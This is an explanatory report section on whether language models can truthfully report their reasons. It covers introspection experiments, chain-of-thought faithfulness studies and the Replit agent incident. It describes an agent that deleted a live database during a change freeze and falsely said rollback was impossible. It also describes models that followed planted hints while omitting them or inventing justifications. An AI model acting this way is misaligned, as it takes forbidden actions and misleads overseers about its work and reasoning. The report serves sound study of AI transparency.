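Anthropic's software used to automatically remove a model's chain of thought from previous turns, according to the company's *Understanding the context window*. If a user asked "why?" in the next message, the model no longer had access to the reasoning behind its answer. The words of the answer were unchanged, but the model had to recompute their activations without that reasoning, much as in the MEMENTO test.

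The defaults have since changed. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and their successors now keep their reasoning from every earlier turn, as do Claude Haiku 5.5 and all the Fable and Mythos models. Older Claude models keep it only until the current turn ends. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models receive the available reasoning from earlier turns by default, but its earlier models don't. For Google's Gemini 3 models, an application has to send back encrypted records of the reasoning to preserve the full context, according to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*. The earlier reasoning is therefore more likely to be available to an officer using a current model, but this depends on how the application was built.

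The reason for a choice can also be lost during a long task. The support article *Preserved thinking* describes a feature Anthropic calls compaction, which can replace older turns with a summary while keeping the newest ones word for word. If the summary leaves out the reason, any explanation the model later gives for that choice is a guess.

A change of model may go unnoticed. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude Opus 5.5 can't read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1. If an application switches from Fable to Opus partway through a conversation, the software drops the unreadable reasoning without an error, and Opus answers without it. The switch can happen without the developer choosing it, for instance when one model refuses a request and another takes over. OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only within the same family. Even when the new model can read the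 old reasoning, it has different weights and so computes different activations from it, which means it is explaining another model's decision from a written record.

Much the same applies to teams of agents. When a model from another company takes a turn in a conversation with Claude, Claude receives that model's contribution as text and a list of the tools it used. If an agent at Army Cyber Command reports to its human team on another agent's work, it can draw only on what the other agent left behind.

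Even when a model still has its reasoning, the person questioning it usually can't see the original. Anthropic shows users at most a summary written by a different model, and it encrypts the original to stop others from using it to train rival models without permission. Several of its recent models may also refuse to print their reasoning in a reply. OpenAI's software doesn't return the reasoning text either. A user can compare the explanation with a summary but can't tell what the summary left out.

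### How a model adds 36 and 59

Models can also explain an answer wrongly when the record is complete. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, using attribution graphs, which map how patterns in a model's activations contribute to an output. The model used parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. Another found the last digit using what amounts to a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

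The researchers then asked the model in the same conversation how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9.

This explanation fully justifies the answer, since anyone who follows the steps will get 95. It is partly right about how the model got there, because the 6 and the 9 did determine the last digit. But it leaves out the estimate and includes a carried 1 that doesn't appear in the trace. People can't report how they know that 6 and 9 make 15 either, but they can usually tell you whether they carried the 1.

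This is a single sum by a model that is now old, and attribution graphs capture only part of what a model computes, so we can't infer from this example how often explanations go wrong. It does show that a model can explain its answer incorrectly even when asked immediately afterwards, with all the keys and values available.

### Why the familiar explanation wins

The way developers train models makes this result unsurprising. In the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge quantity of text, most of it by people. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

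*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token *x*ₜ that actually came next. A token that the model thought 90% likely adds about 0.1 to *L*, and one it thought 10% likely adds about 2.3.

The model lowers *L* on a sum by predicting the right answer, using any internal method that produces it. When the text is somebody's explanation of a sum, the model lowers *L* by predicting what people write, which is that they carried the 1. The formula doesn't compare the explanation with the method, so a model that carried the 1 would get the same score for that explanation as a model that combined an estimate with a last digit. In effect, the model learns to add and to explain addition as separate skills.

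This resembles what Nisbett and Wilson proposed about people, and it suggests when a model's explanation is likely to be right. Like the readers of the job application, a model should explain its answers most accurately when the cause is one people often mention, and also when its method resembles a person's. It should be least accurate about causes that few people would think to give, such as the order of a list.

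Later training on human feedback probably strengthens the tendency. A rater might compare two replies to "How did you get 95?", one that describes carrying the 1 and another that reads, "I estimated about 92 and knew it had to end in 5." The second is closer to the truth, but it looks like careless arithmetic, and a sensible rater who sees only the text might well prefer the first. Training then makes replies like the first more likely.

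Herrewijnen and colleagues also point to sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with or flatter users. A sycophantic model may give whatever reason the questioner seems to expect. Raters can reward accuracy about things they can check, such as whether the model opened a certain file, but not about the model's activations.

### The Replit agent

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, a company that makes software for building apps, when the agent deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When he questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission, panicked when its queries came back empty, and destroyed months of work. It also wrote that a rollback, which restores an earlier version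 of the database, would not work.

The rollback worked. Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database that the agent had called it impossible and claimed that every version of the database was gone. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

This false statement was about Replit's product, not the agent's inner workings. Lemkin was in much the same position as the lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real. He could check the guide or try the rollback without knowing whether the agent could introspect. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account of the damage. But a challenge alone might not have settled the matter, because models readily change their answers under pressure.

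The agent's claim that it panicked is harder to assess. People who delete something important often say they panicked, so a model would learn to give that reason from human text. The public reports don't show whether any internal state of the agent corresponded to panic. The tone of the conversation may also have affected the explanation. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin berated the agent and had it write a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support staff. After that much accusation, a model is likely to produce a dramatic confession whatever caused the deletion.

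Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company responded with measures that don't depend on knowing why the agent did it. It began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

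## Which of its internal states a model can report

Nobody can check the Replit agent's claim of panic against a record of its activations. In concept injection, researchers plant a concept in the model's activations, so they know the right answer and can check the model's reply against it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes tests of this kind, run at Anthropic on a range of Claude models.

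### What counts as introspection

Lindsey sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet to count as introspection. First, the description must be *accurate*. Claude's claim that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 fails this condition.

The description also has to be *grounded*, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. A model that describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, is right, but it says this because developers trained it to, not because it inspected itself.

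Lindsey uses *internality* to mean that the state must not influence the description through text the model has already written. If researchers push a model towards some topic, it may write after a few sentences that it seems obsessed with that topic. Anyone reading those sentences could have noticed the same thing. Grounding and internality together are close to what this report calls privileged access.

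The remaining condition, *metacognitive representation*, is the hardest to test. Researchers could stimulate whatever makes a model likely to write "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model might begin with "I am thinking about", a natural opening, and the stimulation would then make "love" the next word. The answer would be accurate, grounded and internal, but the model would not have represented anything about its own state before writing the word. Lindsey requires the model to have represented something like "a thought about love" beforehand, and he concedes that his experiments provide only indirect evidence of this.

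### Planting a concept

To plant the concept of dust, Lindsey first recorded the model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about dust." He then subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. The result is a list of numbers, a vector *v*, that roughly stands for dust. During the test, software adds the vector to the model's activations *h* at one layer:

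*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *α* sets the strength of the injection. The text that the model reads stays the same.

Researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" and ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. To succeed, the model has to say that it notices an injection before it names the right concept. Otherwise it might be working out the answer from its own words. In one trial with a vector for "amphitheaters", the model denied noticing anything, called its mental state "my typical amphitheaters", and only then corrected itself. This trial fails the internality condition because the model could have inferred the injection from what it had just written.

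Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best layer and injection strength. The publicly released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, but some versions trained to avoid refusals did. To check whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. It didn't say yes any more often.

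So in this test, a "yes" from Opus 4.1 was good evidence of an injection, but a "no" was very weak evidence that there hadn't been one. The prompt also made the task easier by telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injection. Even the successful answers contained details he couldn't verify, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

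### Words the model did not choose

Another of Lindsey's experiments tests introspection indirectly. The model reads a sentence and is asked for the word that comes to mind, but the software fills in an unrelated answer for it, such as "bread". When asked whether it meant to say that, the model usually replies that it was an accident.

Lindsey then injected the vector for "bread" into the model's activations on the earlier sentence, before the word appeared. Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often. Injecting the vector after the word had no such effect, and Lindsey used vectors for other words as a further control. The model seems to check the word against its earlier activations. The keys and values of earlier text make this check possible, and these results are evidence that a model sometimes performs it.

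After the model accepted "bread" as its own word, however, it made up explanations of why the word had come to mind. It retracted one because it was so odd, but gave another confidently. Its activations contained a representation of bread but no record that a researcher had put it there. People in the face study made up explanations in much the same way. A planning system might use its earlier activations to answer "Did you mean to recommend the northern road?" and still make up its answer to "Why?"

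### Noticing that something is odd

In Lindsey's injection trials, "someone altered my activations" is true exactly when "something here is unusual" is true. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated the two statements in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding a "gaslight" condition. They told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept, but they didn't inject anything.

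Outside researchers can't alter Claude's activations, so they used openly available models. At first, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B showed much the same pattern as Claude, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But both models also reported injections in the gaslight trials. When the researchers added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may have detected only that something was odd.

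Lindsey has some evidence against the simplest version of this for Claude. In a separate test, Claude models could often name a word injected over a sentence and also copy the sentence exactly, so they weren't just mistaking the injection for text. Detecting that something was odd also would not explain how Opus 4.1 named the concept. But Lindsey finds the naming unsurprising, since models tend to talk about a concept that has been added to their activations. He thinks it is more interesting that the model noticed an injection at all, which Singh and colleagues question.

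They also argue that even a model that passed their test might not be introspecting in the strong sense. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeded a threshold. The rule would be reliable without representing anything about the system's own states. They conclude only that success in these tests doesn't show that models can introspect, not that models can't. They ask for evidence from inside the model of a separate monitoring process.

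In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible for introspection. Their model reads a prompt with ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of the words or at none, and the model must answer with that word's label or "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't get the answer by reading its own output.

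| Model | Names the right position after an injection | Answers "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The researchers kept only the concepts that each model located best in earlier trials, so the figures in the first column would probably be lower for concepts in general. False alarms were also much more common than with Claude. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

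An attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Zou and colleagues found that a set of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, affected whether the model reported a position at all. These made up 3% to 4% of each model's heads. One or two heads in a later layer, the router heads, helped select the position. When the researchers used the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another, the model usually named the second word. When they restored the gate heads' normal outputs, the model tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still carried the location.

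Zou and colleagues argue that detecting a change in one's own activations counts as introspection under Lindsey's conditions, provided the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change. They therefore don't accept anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection. A general sense of oddness is also an unlikely explanation, because models did poorly in the controls, where the researchers either wrote the concept into the text as an ordinary word or injected random vectors of the same size.

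This is good evidence that a model's report can depend on a particular state in a particular place. I doubt it would satisfy Singh and colleagues, because a smoke alarm with ten sensors can also indicate which room is on fire. The answer is also limited for someone asking "why", because "position six" gives the concept's location but not its effect on the rest of the computation.

### The J-lens

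Injection experiments show which states a model can report when a researcher plants them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find out which of its ordinary activations a model can report. They tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

If someone slightly changes one number in a token's list at a middle layer, the numbers at the final layer change a little too, both for that token and for later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these sensitivities. It gives the change in each final number for a small change in each earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues compute one such table for each layer *l*:

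*J*ₗ = E[ ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*) ]

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the list for token *t* at layer *l*, and *t*′ is the same token or any later one. E means the average over all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 sample texts. To read a list *h* from layer *l*, they calculate

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

where *norm* rescales the numbers, *W* is the model's own table for turning final numbers into token scores, and *softmax* turns those scores into probabilities. The result is a ranking of words that the activations would, on average, dispose the model to write, either now or later.

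Averaging across texts makes this a measure of what the model *could* say. In a question about legs, activations that represent a spider may push the model towards "eight". They wouldn't in most other texts, so that effect largely averages out and the push towards "spider" remains.

In one experiment, the researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer component of the activations with an equal amount of the rugby component, the model answered "Rugby".

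Each word in the model's vocabulary has its own vector in the lens. The J-space is the researchers' name for the activations that can be made by combining a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. To test whether the model's reports depend on the J-space in particular, they split the activations for various concepts into a part inside it and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping in another concept's inside part put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the outside part did so in 5%.

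The J-space also helps explain the injection results. Gurnee and colleagues identified the attention heads best at passing its contents from one token to another. When they switched off the top 1% of these heads, the model's rate of reporting an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads caused no such drop.

Some of these reportable contents influence what the model writes. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word appears nowhere in the text. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became 6. Similar swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of 50 such questions. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to ask a model for its reasons, because a step that led to the answer was in a form the model could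 put into words.

### The Spanish passage

Another experiment shows why that isn't always enough. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage without naming the language, followed by various tasks. In each task, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
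| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted switches language | Yes | Yes |

The swap changed what the model said about the language but not the language it wrote in. Results were similar across eight passages. The model evidently used other information about the language, outside the J-space, to continue the text.

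The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, including those where swapping it made no difference. A concept can therefore be present and reportable even when the model doesn't use it to produce its output. If the lens showed "bridges" as the officer's system wrote "northern", the system might truthfully report that it had represented bridges, but the order of the roads in his request might still have determined its choice. To find out, a researcher would have to swap "bridges" for another concept in the activations, or reorder the roads in the request, and see whether the recommendation changed.

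A question can also bring information into the J-space. When Claude continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it breaks each line in about the right place without any numbers appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing the forties with the sixties changed that answer to 65, but the same swap didn't move the line breaks. So a correct answer about a line's length doesn't mean the model had the number in reportable form when it broke the line.

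### How much a model can report at once

About 25 of the lens's vectors are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. At most a few dozen concepts are therefore reportable at once, and the number of separate ideas is smaller because several vectors often represent one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any point across all the middle layers, and one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared after the first few, including some it hadn't reached yet, apparently because it was representing the category.

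These limits apply to one token at a time. The contents of the J-space change as the model reads and writes, and the model can retrieve earlier contents through attention, so many more than 25 concepts can pass through the J-space during a long task.

Another experiment gives some idea of how much of the model's work happens outside the J-space, which the share of variance doesn't measure. At each token, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active vectors, apart from those for words the model was about to write. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, find answers in a passage and do well on multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell, and was almost zero when they removed vectors across the widest range of layers. The model seems to do a lot of competent processing with little use of the part that supports its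 reports. If a colleague asks about that processing, the model will still produce an answer, but it may have to infer or invent it.

The lens is incomplete. It has vectors only for single tokens, so a concept such as a fuel convoy might appear as "fuel" and "convoy", or not clearly at all. It also lists words without showing how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all be present, but the list doesn't show that the model got from one to another, which is what someone asking "why" wants to know. Gurnee and colleagues can't interpret some of the readings, predict whether a new task will use the J-space, or say what causes information to enter it.

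### A comparison with the human brain

The paper takes its title from global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. According to the theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised processes that we are unaware of. We become conscious of a piece of information when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for many of those processes to use it, including the ones that produce speech.

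In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop this theory, call the discovery of the J-space a landmark. They note that nobody designed Claude to have a workspace, and suggest that brains and language models may both develop one because it is useful for flexible reasoning. They are well informed but not independent, since the theory is partly theirs and the Anthropic team ran some of the experiments in response to their comments.

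Dehaene and Naccache also describe important differences between Claude and the human brain. A brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, while a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. Claude has no body, and it has no lasting memory of particular episodes, because a conversation doesn't change its weights. Its capacity of about 25 concepts seems large compared with human working memory, which is usually estimated at three or four items, though Dehaene and Naccache accept that many of the 25 overlap.

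They think that human introspection is largely restricted to slow, step-by-step thinking, which is close to what Ericsson and Simon concluded. They cite Claude's false account of how it does addition as a sign that it may have a similar restriction, but they consider the evidence insufficient so far. The two groups differ over what the J-space implies about consciousness, though the answer doesn't affect which states a model can report. Dehaene and Naccache believe that consciousness consists of functions like those of the J-space, while Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

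### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports with the guesses of observers. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, made a similar comparison between language models. They asked a model about its answer to a prompt without letting it write that answer first. For example, they asked for the second character of the model's completion of "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u".

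Models were poor at predicting their own behaviour until researchers trained them on examples of it. The researchers then trained a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour and tested how well both predicted the first model's behaviour on new tasks. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, at 49.4% against 36.6%. More training examples didn't close the gap.

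Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by computing the answer internally and then extracting the character. This would explain why it failed on longer outputs, such as predicting the protagonist of a story it would write. A model can forecast its answer correctly in this way without any information about what caused that answer.

One negative result bears more directly on whether models can report what causes their answers. The researchers trained models to predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would influence their answers. Llama predicted its own susceptibility with 74.5% accuracy, no better than GPT-4o, which predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

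Song and colleagues (2025) doubt that even the positive results require introspection. In Lindsey's summary of their work, models predict one another better the more alike they are, so a model could predict itself best simply because it is most like itself. Song and colleagues found no advantage beyond that similarity. They also proposed a stricter test, in which a model introspects only if its method of learning about its own states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. Lindsey accepts that models have privileged access to the concepts they have learned, but prefers to call Binder and colleagues' result self-modelling because it doesn't show that a model is aware of its own processing.

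Singh and colleagues used an even simpler outside predictor, a classifier given only the words of the input, to re-examine an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. In that experiment, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some sentences with their labels, and had it label new ones. The model did better than chance, as if it could read its own activations. But the classifier did as well or better using only the numbers that represent the words before the model's first layer processes them.

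In a variant of the experiment, the groups had tracked whether a sentence described something unethical, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. When Singh and colleagues defined the groups with shuffled labels, so that they no longer tracked the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label. Before the shuffle, the model had probably been judging the sentences themselves, as any reader could.

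They found the same problem in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave models false evidence, for instance that the capital of France is Rome. The models then had to predict, on a three-grade scale, how strongly their activations favoured each answer. A classifier that saw only the two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", matched or beat the models. For the true answer, it predicted the grade correctly 55% of the time, compared with 48% for Google's Gemma.

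This removes two pieces of evidence for privileged access but doesn't show that models lack it. Singh and colleagues didn't run their classifiers on the task used by Binder and colleagues, whom they credit with controlling for what an outsider could learn. Their result suggests checking any explanation a model gives of itself by asking whether someone who had seen only the question could have given the same one.

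### Reporting what drove a choice

The experiments in *Self-Interpretability* come closest to a real "why" question, because the researchers asked models what they had weighed in making a decision. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. For each character, they drew five random weights, such as how much Macbeth cared about ceiling height, and trained the models on 50 choices that followed those weights. The training text never stated the weights.

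The researchers then estimated the weights each model used from its new choices, and separately asked it to report them. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't relying on common sense about what people want in a flat. They also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because each report came from a separate conversation.

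A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations for other characters rose to 0.74 and 0.75, which account for about 55% of the variation. People choosing between homes did somewhat better in the study by Morris and colleagues, though they were reporting their own preferences.

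Singh and colleagues point out that these reports may draw on stored knowledge instead of monitoring a decision as it happens. The reports would still be useful, because an officer could learn, for example, that his planning system generally gives bridges twice the weight of distance. But a general policy doesn't explain a particular recommendation if something else, such as the order of the list, affected it.

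It is also possible for a model to learn the right report and the right choices separately, so that the report is accurate without being grounded. In October 2026, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside models for a cause that the two share. They trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion weights on the same kind of choices, and compared it at two points in training:

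| Point in training | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier point, the model chose well but could barely report how it chose. It later learned to report its weights, without any training on reports.

Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models whose members made similar choices, with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. They estimated how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting. In the accurate reporters, both contributions peaked at layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, reporting still peaked at layer 38 but choosing peaked at layer 49. The overlap between the two tasks, where 1 means an identical pattern, averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

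A model seems able to report its preferences only if training has stored them in layers early enough for the layers that produce reports to use them. The researchers found further support for this in a smaller model, which reported its weights poorly after training on all 40 of its layers. When they confined training to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate.

This is the best evidence so far that a model's stated reasons can share a cause with its decisions. It comes from a narrow case, in which the researchers installed the preferences themselves and each was a simple weighted sum. The test also requires access to the model's weights, so the officer couldn't run it on a system he can reach only through a company's servers.

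## Whether the reasoning a model writes down is the reasoning it uses

An officer whose planning system runs on a company's servers can't inspect the model's weights, but he may be able to read its chain of thought. This looks like better evidence of its reasons than the answer it gives when he later asks why. The model wrote the reasoning before it recommended the northern road, so it had no recommendation yet to defend. The reasoning was also in the model's input when it computed the recommendation, so it could affect the choice. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to thinking aloud, where the steps people say feed back into their thinking.

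In symbols, the model takes a question *x*, draws a chain of thought *c*, and then draws an answer *y*:

*c* ~ *p*(*c* | *x*), then *y* ~ *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*)

The answer depends on the question *x* as well as on the written reasoning *c*, because the model can still read the question while it writes the answer. A detail of the question, such as the order of the roads, can therefore affect the answer without changing the written reasoning. It can also affect both, so that the model argues for the northern road and then recommends it.

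### Reasoning the answer needs, and reasoning it doesn't

Sometimes a model has to write out the steps to reach an answer. At other times the answer is in effect already fixed, and the written steps only justify it. Emmons and colleagues (2025) called the first case computation and the second rationalization, as Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) explain in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*.

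Some tasks require a model to write out intermediate steps, because a standard model runs through its layers only once per token, which limits how many steps it can do in a row. Suppose the planning system has to time a convoy over thirty stretches of road, where each departure depends on the previous arrival. If the model has too few layers to do this in one pass, it has to write down intermediate times, which the officer can follow. But picking whichever road is listed first takes hardly any steps, so the influences the officer most wants to know about may be the ones the model least needs to write down.

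Models also seem to make some judgments before they start reasoning. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examined how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B evaluate sources. All four can answer with or without written reasoning. They responded to whether a source sounded methodical but treated impossible statistics almost exactly like valid ones, even with reasoning turned on. A model with this weakness might write a careful paragraph on why it trusts a road survey when it actually trusts the survey because of its tone.

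### The hint experiment

Researchers can check a chain of thought for a missing cause if they plant the cause themselves. The usual experiment goes like this:

1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to another option, for instance by adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to C.
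4. They check whether the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to the prompt, such as an authority's opinion or a pattern in the position of the correct answers. These features shifted the models' answers on a range of reasoning tasks, but the models didn't mention them when explaining their answers. The result is similar to the one with the stockings, but here the researchers could compare the same model's answers with and without the bias.

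Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method in 2025 to two models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, including answers placed in a question's metadata and information that the model should not have had. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains of reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

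Chen and colleagues also rewarded models during training for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to use the hints but acknowledged them less than 2% of the time. They often made up a false argument for the wrong answer instead, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The rewards depended only on the answer, so mentioning the hint did not increase them.

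### What the newer repeats found

Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with publicly available weights, in 41,832 runs on 498 questions. When a hint influenced the model's answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged it 39.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. When Young compared three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A difference of that size could change the ranking of models with similar scores, but it could not explain the 50-point gap between Seed-1.6-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

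Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven models in October 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it had answered correctly at least twice in four attempts, so it rarely needed help. The simple version of the hint put a wrong answer in a tag near the question. They scored each model by

Δ = (share of questions on which it takes the hint without acknowledging it) − (share on which it picks that option with no hint)

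A model that follows the hint without mentioning it on 30% of the questions, and would have picked the same option on 5% anyway, scores 0.25. The actual scores ranged from 0.03 for two openly available models, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B, to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but left them out of its reasoning at an average rate. GPT-5.5 followed them moderately often but was the most likely to leave them out. Testing how easily a model can be swayed therefore doesn't show how often its written reasoning will mention what swayed it.

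In another version, the model had to work out the hinted answer from a rule, usually some arithmetic. Silent hint-taking then fell to about the no-hint level for most models, and GPT-5.5's score dropped to 0.05. Opus 4.8 still took many of these harder hints, but almost always acknowledged them. This supports Emmons and colleagues' claim that a model can't easily leave out a cause it must write down to use. They had tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot and colleagues concede that the models might have been unable to work out some hints, or less willing to follow a hint once they had to reason about it openly.

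Models also differ in how much they need to write out their reasoning for a given task. The researchers measured how much written reasoning improved each model's accuracy at working out hints. For hints that required multiplying large numbers, writing raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Opus 4.8's by 12 at most. Even when models could have worked out a hint silently, they usually wrote it down. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made this a habit. If so, further training could remove it.

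They found some evidence of how training affects such habits in OLMo-3, a model whose developers have published versions from several stages of its training. After training on example answers, the model often took hints but was most open about doing so. It would typically find the right answer, notice that the planted one was different, and write that it was going with the planted one anyway. The next stage trained it on preferences between pairs of replies. After that, it took fewer hints, but when it did take one, it tended to rework its argument until it reached the hinted answer and present the result as its own. This is only one family of models, but the finding is consistent with the worry that training on preferences favours explanations that read well.

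### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), object that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. Suppose the officer's request calls the northern road "the usual route". The system then writes three sentences about the northern bridges and none about the southern ones, and recommends the northern road. The phrase affected the steps, which led to the recommendation, so the reasoning correctly describes part of what happened. Exame reports that for some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that the hint test had rejected. The original experiments used three small models, the largest with 8 billion weights, so the proportion may not hold for the systems people work with.

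I think the objection is right that the hint test measures whether the reasoning leaves out a cause, not whether its steps are false. That is less comforting for the officer, because he could check every sentence about the bridges and still not learn that a phrase he used had influenced the system's answer.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A model's acknowledgment rate for misleading hints may therefore be a poor guide to how often it will acknowledge good information that it relied on.

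Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that such tests will stop working as models improve, because better models will no longer follow planted hints. They quote Anthropic's admission in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning was faithful. The problem had not fully arrived by October, though, since GPT-5.5 still followed simple hints on questions it could answer without them.

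### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning written by Claude models, rather than the question as in the hint experiment, to see whether the answers would change. They cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text.

Suppose the planning system has written that the northern bridges can carry 60 tonnes. A researcher changes this to 6 tonnes, leaves the rest alone, and has the model continue. If it now recommends the southern road, the sentence about the bridges had some effect. If it still recommends the northern road, the answer didn't depend on that sentence being true. The researcher can also delete the second half of the reasoning and ask for an immediate answer, to test whether the model needed that half.

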